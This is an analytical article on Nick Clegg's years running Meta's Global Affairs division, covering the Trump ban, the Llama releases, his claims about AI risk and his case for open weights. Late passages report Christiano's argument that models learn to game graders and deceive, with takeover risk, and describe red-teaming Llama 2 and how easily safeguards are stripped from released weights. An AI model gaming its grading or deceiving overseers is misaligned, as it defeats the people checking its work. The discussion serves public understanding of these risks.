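# Meta Global Affairs under Nick Clegg, 2018 to 2025, and its turn to AI policy

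## Nick Clegg's job at Facebook and Meta, 2018 to 2025

Sir Nick Clegg is a British politician who led the Liberal Democrats from 2007 to 2015 and was deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015. From October 2018 until early 2025 he ran Global Affairs, the division of Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) that handles public policy, government relations and the public defence of the company's decisions. For the first four years the work mostly concerned political speech, election interference and privacy on social media. In 2023 Meta began to release its Llama series of large language models, and Clegg became the company's main public voice on the risks of AI, on whether developers should give their models away and on what governments should regulate.

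### Hiring and remit

Facebook hired Nick Clegg, a former UK deputy prime minister, in 2018 after months of political scandal. Lawmakers were already angry about Russian disinformation around the 2016 US election when the company acknowledged in March 2018 that the data of up to 87 million people had ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Elliot Schrage, who had led Facebook's response to these scandals, stepped down in June. According to Firstpost's *Facebook hires ex UK deputy prime minister Nick Clegg* (2018), Clegg took over on 22 October and reported to Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. Two years earlier, he had criticised Facebook in a newspaper article, calling its Californian culture "a little grating" and doubting that companies like it paid all the tax they could.

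*Who Is Nick Clegg, Facebook’s New Head of Global Affairs?* (Bach, 2018) cites a Guardian report that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, courted Clegg for months and won him over by guaranteeing him a leading role in the company's strategy. *Facebook’s unlikely new public face* (Kahn, 2022) describes the memo Clegg wrote when applying. In it, he argued that Facebook's biggest problem was the public's belief that it had too much power, and that a single company, as opposed to elected governments, could not go on policing speech on that scale. Clegg returned to this theme over the next six years. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that his pay included stock worth $12.3 million a year on top of a salary.

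Global Affairs combined work that many companies keep separate. Its policy staff wrote and interpreted the rules on what users may post, its lobbyists dealt with governments, and its communications staff answered the press. Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had been White House deputy chief of staff under George W. Bush, oversaw US policy and later served as Clegg's deputy. Richard Allan, a former Liberal Democrat member of parliament who had helped recruit Clegg, ran policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

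In his author biography on Penguin's *Nick Clegg* page, Clegg says he was the company's "chief policy decision-maker". The biography lists decisions on Donald Trump's account, misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic and Russian state media after the invasion of Ukraine. It is promotional, but reporting from the time supports much of the claim. The limits of his authority are harder to see from outside. Ben Scott, who directs Reset, a group that campaigns for strict regulation of technology companies, told Kahn that Facebook's response to scandal had moved from apology to "no apologies" after Clegg arrived. Scott did not know whether Clegg had made that choice or only carried it out.

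A 2019 New Statesman profile gives an early example of Clegg's method. At a meeting between large technology companies and politicians, including the British prime minister Theresa May, Clegg coaxed the other companies into a more open mood, and all of them signed a nine-point plan. The plan was voluntary, so each company and country could honour it as it saw fit. The profile favourably describes Clegg as a translator between two groups that had been talking past each other.

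### The Oversight Board and the Trump suspension

Clegg's main answer to the problem in the job memo was the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Facebook's content decisions. He led its creation, and by 2022 it had 23 members, including former politicians, human rights officials and journalists. Meta pays for the board through a trust. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts and accounts, but not its recommendations on wider policy.

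The Oversight Board's hardest case came from a decision that Clegg had pressed for. On the evening of 6 January 2021, after Trump's supporters had stormed the US Capitol, Zuckerberg, Sandberg, Kaplan and Clegg spoke by phone and agreed to suspend Trump's account for 24 hours. More calls followed that night. According to Kahn, Clegg argued for an indefinite ban because Trump might advocate violence, Zuckerberg agreed, and Clegg drafted the main points of the post in which Zuckerberg announced the ban the next morning. Clegg then wanted to refer the ban to the board. Some colleagues thought this was risky and expected a veto. Zuckerberg replied, "Nick, I defer to you," according to a New York Times account that Kahn cites.

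In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Donald Trump's suspension but rejected the open-ended penalty as arbitrary. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that reflected the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm, under rules that were clear, necessary and proportionate. On 4 June Clegg announced a two-year suspension, counted from 7 January. Ortutay (2021) reported that, to decide whether to end it, Facebook would ask experts whether the risk to public safety had receded and would look at violence, restrictions on peaceful assembly and other signs of civil unrest.

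On 25 January 2023 Clegg said that test had been met. He wrote in a post that the risk "has sufficiently receded" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). Trump could return, but with heavier penalties for repeat offences, up to another two-year suspension. Clegg described the process to the news site Axios as "our decision on our terms" (*Facebook to reinstate Trump*, 2023).

Clegg proposed the ban on Trump, sent it to the Oversight Board for review, announced the test for lifting it and later announced that Trump had passed. The board made Facebook replace the indefinite ban with a fixed one and give reasons, which was an improvement on a decision made on a late-night call. It also asked Facebook to investigate how its own platforms had contributed to the events of 6 January, but could not force the company to do so. Kahn found in 2022 that Facebook had not investigated.

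In an interview with the US broadcaster NPR, included in WLRN's *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg talks about his new book* (2025), Clegg called himself "instrumental and key" in the decision to ban Trump. He defended the ban as understandable in the circumstances, because Trump had broken the company's rules and powerful people should not be exempt from them, but he felt "very uneasy about the precedent". By then Meta had agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension.

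Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and media, told Kahn that Clegg was following the company's old playbook of "deny, deflect and distract". Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, doubted that governments wanted to take over the hard decisions about speech, as Clegg proposed. If Meyers was right, the company would keep making those decisions itself for a long time, despite Clegg's call for public rules. The same difficulty arose when Clegg began asking governments for rules on AI.

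### The 2020 election studies

In August 2020 Facebook announced a project with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over what the papers concluded. Facebook's staff handled the raw data.

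The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three reported experiments on people who had agreed to take part. For about three months around the election, researchers showed some users posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking, removed reshared posts for others, and cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for another group. These changes altered what people saw, in some cases substantially, but none measurably changed how polarised they were. For the fourth paper, researchers mapped the political news that reached American users and found that conservative and liberal audiences were highly segregated.

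Clegg presented the results as more evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms do not, on their own, cause harmful polarisation. The experiments do not fully support that conclusion. They lasted three months, a short time to undo the effects of years of use, and the participants still lived among people whose feeds had not changed. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the project's independent observer, judged the work sound but called the arrangement independence by permission, because the company controlled the data and knew better than the academics what they could ask for. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking system around the election, so the feed used for comparison was not the usual one.

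### The promotion of February 2022

On 16 February 2022 Zuckerberg made Clegg president of global affairs. In the announcement, quoted in *Meta names Nick Clegg president of global affairs* (Culliford, 2022), Zuckerberg said Meta needed someone "at the level of myself (for our products) and Sheryl (for our business)" to lead on policy everywhere. He said Clegg would now lead on all policy matters, including how Meta dealt with governments considering new rules and how it made the public case for its products. Clegg would report to both Zuckerberg and Sandberg.

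The promotion also reduced Zuckerberg's workload. People familiar with his thinking told Bloomberg that he had spent more time than he liked on content moderation, political advertising and users such as Trump, and wanted to get back to technology (*Meta's Nick Clegg promoted as Zuckerberg steps back from policy*, Gulf News). At the time that meant the metaverse, Meta's plan for a shared virtual world. Clegg published an 8,000-word essay on it in May 2022, arguing that technology companies should not set its rules alone. Sandberg announced her resignation the following month, and Kahn judged that this left Clegg the closest to Zuckerberg's equal, in a company where only Zuckerberg's vote counted.

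Accounts differ on how much Clegg achieved with this standing. When Kahn asked for a legislative success, Clegg's spokesperson named the European Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, which Meta had tried to make "workable" rather than block. Scott called the claim "preposterous" and knew of no provision in the Digital Services Act that Meta had changed.

Clegg made his later arguments about AI under a division of labour set by Zuckerberg, who handled products and left policy to Clegg. Under that division, whether to build a language model and in what form to release it were product decisions. Clegg could advise Zuckerberg, who listened to him, but Clegg's formal task was to explain the decisions to governments and the public.

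### The turn to AI in 2023

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It can answer a question, summarise a document or write computer code by making one prediction after another. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to improve the predictions.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines, and lets people use the model only through a website or a paid connection, can watch for abuse, change the model's behaviour or switch it off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights as files that anyone can download. People with suitable computers can then run the model, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the files. Outside researchers also benefit, because they can study the model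 without the kind of permission that the election researchers had needed.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Meta had a strong research laboratory but nothing comparable on the market. On 24 February 2023 the laboratory announced LLaMA, a family of four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories had to apply for access, which Meta would grant case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Three days later Zuckerberg announced a new product group, outside Clegg's division, to work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material).

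The controls on LLaMA lasted about a week. In early March someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the online forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta asked some websites to take copies down but kept giving researchers access. LLaMA was now one of the most capable language models that anyone could run at home, though Meta had not chosen to release it to the public.

The White House did not yet treat Meta as a leader in AI. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI there to discuss the risks of AI, but the White House did not invite Meta. An official said the meeting was for companies then leading the field, particularly in consumer products.

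On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, the two senior members of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, given how few protections it had put around the release, and warned that it could be used for fraud, spam, malware and harassment. They compared LLaMA with ChatGPT, which refused some requests that LLaMA fulfilled, such as writing a message from a fraudster posing as somebody's son in need of money. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before release, what it had done since the leak, and what its policy would be for later models.

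The senators had addressed Zuckerberg, but it was Clegg's job to answer such questions in public. At the end of June he published a long post on how AI ranks what people see on Facebook and Instagram, along with 22 "system cards", short explanations of how particular ranking systems work. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, this time with downloadable weights and a licence that let most businesses use it free of charge. Clegg later publicly defended the release against the charge that it was reckless. Within five months Meta had gone from vetting individual researchers to offering a model to nearly everyone. Three days after the release, Meta was one of seven companies that made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. It had not been included in the White House meeting in May.

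Meta's policy staff had worked on AI since before the language models through Open Loop, a programme that tries out draft rules with companies before governments adopt them. In a European trial that reported in January 2021, ten AI companies worked through a draft procedure for assessing the risks of automated decisions and described where it helped and where it confused them. Later trials tested requirements in the EU's draft AI Act and, from late 2023, the voluntary risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Such trials are a good way to find rules that engineers cannot follow, but they are less useful for judging whether a rule protects anyone, because the participants are the companies that would have to obey it.

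Meta consulted the public through its Community Forum on generative AI, which it ran in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab specialises in giving ordinary people briefing materials and time to discuss a question before polling them. Some 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities were content for a chatbot to draw on a user's past conversations and to seem human, provided that people knew. The forum resembled the Oversight Board, but its results did not bind Meta, whereas the board could overrule the company on particular cases.

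### Departure and later interests

Clegg announced his departure on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Trump's second inauguration. Kaplan succeeded him, and Kevin Martin, a former Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, took Kaplan's old post. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta’s Clegg to Exit; Kaplan Promoted to Global Affairs Chief* describes the changes as a way to put well-connected Republicans in charge of policy. Clegg said he would spend a few months handing over, and he reportedly left in March 2025.

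Clegg gave no political reason for leaving in his farewell statement. He wrote that it was "the right time for me to move on" and that Kaplan was "quite clearly the right person for the right job at the right time" (Oreskovic, 2025, *Meta's powerful policy boss Nick Clegg is out*). Friends said he had been thinking about how to spend the rest of his working life. Hayward (2025), in *Has Facebook fallen in behind Trump?*, found Trump's victory the more plausible explanation. Zuckerberg had dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago and given $1 million to the inauguration fund, and Clegg, a liberal, pro-European former politician who had pressed for the 2021 ban, was an awkward envoy to the new White House. Within days of the announcement, Meta also dropped its US fact-checking programme.

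Clegg's explanation for leaving has become more political over time. In September 2025 he told a Liberal Democrat audience that he "chose to leave" because he feared becoming "an insider". *Nick Clegg saves the internet* (Dunn, 2025), a hostile sketch of the event, also records him saying that Silicon Valley had decided to join itself to the Trump administration, that he "wouldn't have been very helpful" then, and that the people around Trump did not much like him. In June 2026 he went further on the podcast *The Rest is Money*, saying that Zuckerberg's efforts to win Trump's approval were "of course" linked to his exit (GB News, *Nick Clegg quit Meta over US tech giant’s decision*, 2026). He gave as a second reason that Meta's product had turned from something about people into a stream of recommended and often synthetic content, which "was not exactly the kind of thing that appealed to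 me" (Computer Weekly, *The politicisation of Silicon Valley*).

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since Clegg could have resigned by choice and also have seen that the election had made the job unworkable. None of them shows whether Zuckerberg would have kept him on. The later accounts suit someone now free to criticise the company, and they came after Clegg's book, *How to Save the Internet* (September 2025), which was warm about Zuckerberg. Even then he had a doubt about Meta's approach to AI. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg*, that Zuckerberg was pursuing AI with "ruthless focus", but added, "I think the company needs to do more on the why."

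Clegg has financial and professional interests in the subjects he now comments on. Dunn puts the value of the share options he cashed in while at Meta at £24.1 million, and he still held Meta shares worth about $21 million when he announced his departure. He has since joined Hiro Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in Yann LeCun's laboratory. LeCun founded the laboratory after leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist and a prominent defender of open models. In March 2026 Clegg and Sandberg joined the board of Nscale, a London company that builds data centres for AI and had just raised $2 billion. Clegg's book, published before that appointment, urges democracies to cooperate on AI infrastructure, which Nscale sells.

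## How Clegg described the risks of AI

Between July 2023 and September 2024, Clegg argued in interviews, articles and speeches that public fear of AI went beyond what the facts supported. He made five claims: existing models were too crude to pose the dangers people feared; alarm at new technology usually proves groundless; talk of catastrophe distracts from nearer problems; there was time to develop safeguards; and AI is itself a defence against harm. Clegg often combined these claims, but they rest on different evidence and can be judged separately.

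### "Quite stupid" models

On 19 July 2023, the day after Meta released Llama 2, Clegg told the BBC's *Today* programme that many warnings of existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) concerned superintelligent models that "don't currently exist". He said the models Meta was giving away fell far short of that and were in many ways "quite stupid". *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually…* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him describing them as "great gigantic auto-fill tools" that guessed the next word and had "no innate autonomous intelligence at all".

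Clegg held to this description for more than a year. In September 2024, at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, he called language models "guessing machines". According to Chatham House's transcript, *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, he said their "hallucinating", or giving false answers, was a sign that the technology was "way more stupid and rudimentary than people think it is". He added that it was evolving fast.

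Next-word prediction fairly describes how a language model produces text, but it sets no obvious limit on what the model can do. Suppose a passage reads "347 multiplied by 29 is". Unless the model can repeat the answer from its training data, it can reliably predict the next characters, 10,063, only if it has some way of multiplying. Training favours whatever internal methods improve the predictions, and for many kinds of text those methods have to include some of what a person would call reasoning.

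Clegg's other phrase, "vast textual databases", is less accurate. A model's weights take up far less space than the text it learned from, so although it can recite some passages, it cannot look most things up. Besides training models to imitate existing text, developers train them on whether their final answers are correct. They also connect models to other software, so that a predicted word can be part of a command. The model then reads the result and predicts again, and by repeating this it can complete a long piece of work.

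Clegg was right in July 2023 that superintelligent models did not exist, but most of the people he was answering had not said that they did. In March of that year, about 1,100 technologists and researchers had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems because they feared that developers might already be on a path to superintelligence. Clegg's point did little to answer that fear unless there was also a reason to think that such models would not be developed later.

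Clegg treated advanced AI as a distant fantasy when discussing its dangers and as a business goal when discussing its benefits. In January 2024 he wrote in *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand*, a note from the World Economic Forum in Davos, that current tools "don't come close to the levels of superintelligence imagined by science fiction". In the same note he reported Zuckerberg's announcement that week of Meta's long-term aim "to build general intelligence, open source it responsibly", and make it widely available. These passages do not strictly contradict each other. General intelligence usually means the ability to do the full range of human mental work, while superintelligence goes well beyond that, and a company can aim to build something that does not yet exist. Clegg told an audience at Chatham House that Meta was spending around $40 billion that year on new data capacity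 for AI, though he said he might need to check the number.

Much of Clegg's technical view matched that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who was with him at Davos. In June 2023, LeCun had called the idea that AI threatened humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that a system trained on text has no working model of the physical world and cannot plan, so human-level AI would need a different design. He also argued that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human nature onto them. Clegg made the same argument at Chatham House, saying that people "can't resist but project ourselves onto these machines". He also mentioned scientists who thought AI would have to move to designs that need much less data.

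Clegg still leans towards LeCun's view. In *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026), he advises Europe to skip the race to build language models and focus on applications and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. World models are LeCun's preferred approach, and Clegg's investment firm has put money into LeCun's laboratory. Clegg left out that LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually. LeCun disagrees with the pessimists about how soon this will happen, by what route and how dangerous it will be, which is a narrower disagreement than Clegg's talk of science fiction implied.

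### Moral panics and the Bletchley Park summit

In the autumn of 2023, Clegg shifted his focus from AI systems to their critics. He represented Meta at a summit on AI safety that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened for governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Shortly before it opened, he told an audience in London that fears about AI resembled the moral panic about video games in the 1980s, and others about "radio, the bicycle, the internet". Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to…*, also reports that he accused critics of holding a "Dutch auction", trying to outdo one another with outlandish predictions. Clegg recalled forecasts from ten years earlier that automation would by then have left no truck drivers, and said the United States had a shortage of them.

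These examples show that public alarm on its own is weak evidence of danger. They don't show that any particular alarm is false, because Clegg chose only fears that came to nothing. Fears about asbestos and leaded petrol, for example, were justified. The prediction about truck drivers is a better example because it was about AI, gave a date, and proved wrong. But if experts are bad at predicting when AI will advance, that is also a reason to doubt Clegg's confidence that dangerous advances were far off.

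The internet fits Clegg's list badly because, although some people worried too much about it, its builders worried too little. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit's first day and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He quotes Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who admitted that the designers had not envisaged people deliberately exploiting the network to do serious harm. In Martin's view, the public still suffers cyber attacks and other harms every day as a result.

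Moral panics also tend to come from outsiders, and many of the warnings about AI came from people who built it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined hundreds of experts in a short public statement on the dangers. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, suspected a commercial motive, since large companies might find it convenient not to compete with free models. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His reply addresses Ng's suspicion in his own case, but not in the case of companies that kept building AI. The same suspicion applies to Meta, which was giving models away and had its own reasons to want the public calm, though neither motive is evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

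On the morning of 1 November Clegg made a more careful argument on the *Today* programme. Forrest (2023), in *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*, reports that he called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour" but did not want "proximate challenges" to be "crowded out" by speculative predictions. His main example was the use of generative AI in the 2024 elections, and he wanted industry and government to cooperate on this "right now". This argument concerns how to divide limited attention, so a person could agree with it and still think that existential risk was real.

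Clegg was more critical of the summit ten months later. At Chatham House he recalled asking Sunak and his deputy, Oliver Dowden, whether an imaginary "Mrs Miggins" of 56 Orchard Close was keener on AI or more terrified of it after two days of coverage. His answer, for which he offered no polling, was that she was "a lot more worried than before". He wanted politicians to make the case for AI's benefits, such as quicker medical diagnosis and new antibiotics, as well as for safety.

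Martin's history of cyber security supports Clegg's argument better than Mrs Miggins does. Governments once prepared, in good faith, for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and paid less attention to the flawed software that criminals and foreign states were exploiting daily. Martin counted Clegg and LeCun among the summit's optimists and said Meta had put the optimists' case there "in force". He leaned slightly towards that case himself, but thought even the wildest optimist would concede that existential risk needs some monitoring, and he judged the summit a success.

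There is little sign that the talk of extinction crowded out the near-term work Clegg wanted, though companies might have done more without it. Dowden agreed with Clegg about elections and said the summit would discuss them that day, along with bias and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video). Three months later, in February 2024, Meta and dozens of other companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

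### AI as a defence

Clegg's most practical claim was that AI also protects people. The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* records that he offered AI as an answer to hate speech in the July 2023 interview. He repeated the claim on a panel at Davos and again at Chatham House, where he called AI "a sword and a shield" and gave figures. He said hate speech now made up about 0.02% of what people saw on Facebook, or two posts in every 10,000. He said the share had fallen by more than half in two or three years, and gave improvements in AI as the only reason.

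At that rate, someone who looked at 500 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days on average, though targets of hate speech would see much more. Clegg said that outside auditors had checked the figure. It still depends on how Meta defines hate speech, and a narrower definition would lower the percentage even if the posts stayed the same.

The software behind the figure is mostly a set of classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort posts into categories. They do best on material that repeats. Clegg thought Facebook was removing 99.8% of content related to the Islamic State group before any user reported it. They do worse when meaning depends on context. He gave the example of a video of police facing a mob, where the comment "they get what they deserve" could refer to either side. His claim holds for moderation, where a platform could not check billions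 of posts by hand. It has little bearing on the warnings about superintelligence, which concern a different kind of system and failure.

### The 2024 elections

In November 2023 Clegg named the coming elections as the pressing problem. By September 2024 India, Indonesia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and France had voted, and he told Chatham House that it was "striking how little effect AI has had at a systemic level". But campaigners had used it. Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, had addressed voters from prison through an AI avatar. Clegg warned that the picture "almost certainly will change as the technology evolves".

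On 3 December 2024, after the US election, Clegg (2024) reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the main election periods. The figure covered elections in the US, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, France, the UK, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil, and to the European Parliament. He wrote that Meta had taken down around 20 new covert influence operations that year and found that these networks had made only "incremental" gains in productivity from generative AI. Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden in the month before the US election.

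The 1% figure comes from ratings by Meta's outside fact-checking partners, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024), so it covers only the posts they examined. Clegg had explained at Chatham House that automated systems predicted which posts would spread widely and queued them for the fact-checkers to choose from. The fact-checkers could examine only a small number. Full Fact's *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* gives a total of 2,596 cases in six years for one British partner, or about 430 a year. Meta also exempted politicians' own speech from fact-checking, so the count could miss a misleading AI video from a candidate, as well as any fake good enough that nobody noticed it.

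The share also looks small because it measures AI content on political and social subjects against fact-checked misinformation of every kind. If many of the other cases were health hoaxes or scams, AI's share of political misinformation would be higher than 1%.

The figure also does not measure audience. PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) points out that Clegg did not discuss how many views the AI posts had received. He had told Chatham House that the important question about a bad post was "how many human beings have actually seen it?" A fake that reached ten million people would count the same as one that reached a thousand. The 590,000 refusals are also hard to interpret. They show that people wanted such pictures from Meta's tool, but some requests were probably jokes, and people whom Meta refused could have used another company's generator.

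Even so, the figure is useful evidence, because fact-checkers would very likely have rated more AI fakes if these had flooded Facebook and Instagram. Carrier Management (2024) reported that misinformation researchers outside Meta had also seen little effect on public opinion, and that others had quickly exposed well-known fakes, such as an imitation of Biden's voice. Clegg's conclusion that the impact was "modest and limited in scope" is therefore reasonable for Meta's platforms in 2024. It is also awkward for his argument that the summit should concentrate on this near-term danger, since the danger turned out to be small that year. The precautions may have helped, but Meta's figures don't show whether they did or whether there were simply few serious attempts. Meta cannot repeat the count for later American elections because it dropped its US fact-checking programme the following month.

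### Time for safeguards, and the dispute in 2026

In July 2023 Clegg also argued in the *Financial Times* that there was time for both the technology and the guardrails to develop. In the main passage, which Social Media Today quotes, he wrote that there was "a world of difference" between chatbots and the far larger models that might in theory become superintelligent. People were "still in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop". If such advances became more plausible, he wrote, "they may necessitate a different response". He did not say what would count as more plausible, or how much time he thought there was.

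By the autumn of 2026 the argument had become much more heated. In August Hinton warned that advanced AI amounted to "new kinds of beings" whose goals might become increasingly hard to predict. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026) connects his warning with recent incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) attributes the alarm in September to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

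Clegg continued to describe warnings about AI as hyperbole. On 29 October, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg* (Lester, 2026) reported his view that the idea of AI turning into a Terminator-like robot that would "zap us all" was "just nonsense". He had also used the word "hyperbole" in July 2023, about a computer scientist's comparison of Llama 2 to a template for a nuclear bomb.

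AI models have changed a great deal since Clegg called them "quite stupid", and the description no longer fits. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it put public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and any guardrails now have to keep up with that pace.

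METR's measurements do not show that anyone is losing control of these systems, and here Clegg has a point. A model that works for a day on an assigned task and then hands over the result is doing as it was told. For this to lead to catastrophe, the model would also have to acquire aims that its developers did not intend, act on them outside the laboratory, and evade or defeat the people trying to stop it. Some present-day sceptics share Clegg's doubts. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public, and Sinha thinks that misleading metaphors feed both the panic and the hype.

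But people who warn of a loss of control have an argument for those further steps that does not involve a killer robot. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. According to Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’* (November 2026), he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that developers reward models for high scores, which are only a stand-in for helpfulness, and that the models are learning to game the grading. If a model scores well by deceiving the grader, this kind of training makes it more inclined to deceive, and the deception is harder to catch in more capable models. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

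Christiano's estimate of three years is a personal judgement, and others in the field expect a longer wait or a better outcome. But mocking the Terminator does not answer the argument about training, and neither does Clegg's original reassurance, which depended on the models being weak. By September 2026 he did want every AI company to meet common standards of testing and transparency. According to Constantin, his reasons were a public backlash, which he called an "almost pitchfork rebellion", and the concentration of power in a few hands.

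## Clegg's case for releasing AI models openly

Clegg defended Llama 2 partly by arguing that the model was too weak to do much harm. He also argued that open release made AI safer, spread control of the technology, let users keep their data and served Meta's own interests. Critics disputed each of these claims, and some objected to Meta's use of the word "open".

### The Llama 2 licence and the meaning of "open source"

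Meta called Llama 2 "open source". In software the phrase has a settled meaning, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains. Under that definition, anyone may use, change and pass on the program, and the licence may not discriminate against particular people or kinds of work.

The Llama 2 licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse "in its sole discretion". It also barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve another language model, and an attached policy listed forbidden uses. The user limit affected very few firms. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, named Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as likely targets. Meta counted users only in the month before the release, so a start-up that later grew past the limit would keep its rights.

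The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed the lower barriers to powerful AI but asked Meta to correct its description of LLaMa as open source. The organisation rejects limits on use because nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. The public-code operating system Linux, for example, was later used in medical devices, aircraft and rockets. Meta's policy prohibited work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances, though some of that work might be valuable.

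Meta also didn't release the training data, so nobody outside the company can check what went into a model or rebuild it from the start. In autumn 2024 the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation each published a definition of open-source AI that called for information about training data. Llama met neither definition, according to Meyer (2024) in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*.

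"Open-weight" is the accurate term for Llama 2. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that it was "not a fully open source system" but was far more open than other recent releases of leading models. The distinction matters to Clegg's argument because most of his evidence came from fully open software.

### Scrutiny and safety

Clegg based his safety argument on the history of the internet. According to the Chatham House transcript, he said that encryption and the wider cyber security industry relied on open-source technology, which had grown stronger because openness "allows everyone to prod holes and examine it". A company that keeps its system secret has to find and fix every error itself.

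This is a fair account of encryption. Cryptographers publish their methods, invite attacks and keep only the keys secret. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it.

Model weights are much harder to repair than software. Researchers can rarely trace a model's dangerous answers to a faulty line, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. The developer has to train the model further and publish a new version, but copies of the old one stay wherever they were downloaded. Old software lingers too, but a bank that runs a flawed program has good reason to replace it, since the bank is the likely victim, whereas someone who wants dangerous answers has good reason to keep the flawed model. Removing a released model's safeguards also takes far less money and skill than training a new model, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation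 Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

On the BBC in July 2023, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, warned of the danger of misuse and made a comparison to nuclear bombs, which Clegg dismissed as hyperbole. She also asked whether the industry could be trusted to regulate itself. Clegg replied that Llama 2 could not even generate images, let alone build a bioweapon. His answer was reasonable for Llama 2, but it did not address Hall's question about who should decide when a later model was too dangerous to release.

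Clegg also answered that Meta had tested Llama 2 before releasing it. More than 350 people, including specialists in cyber security and election fraud, tried to draw harmful answers from the model, and Meta trained it further on what they found. Meta's technical paper reported that, for the smallest model, the number of successful attacks each tester devised per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Clegg said in Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* that questions about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had led to "very marginal" issues that "could easily be mitigated".

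The released model resisted the testers' attacks better than earlier drafts had, but other attacks might still succeed. The results also give little information about copies that their owners have changed.

Clegg wrote in January 2024 that Meta had also submitted Llama 2 to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 hackers could test it. The conference was in August 2023, about three weeks after the release, so its findings could improve later models but not the copies people already had. The test is also weak evidence for openness in particular, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic submitted models too, without publishing their weights.

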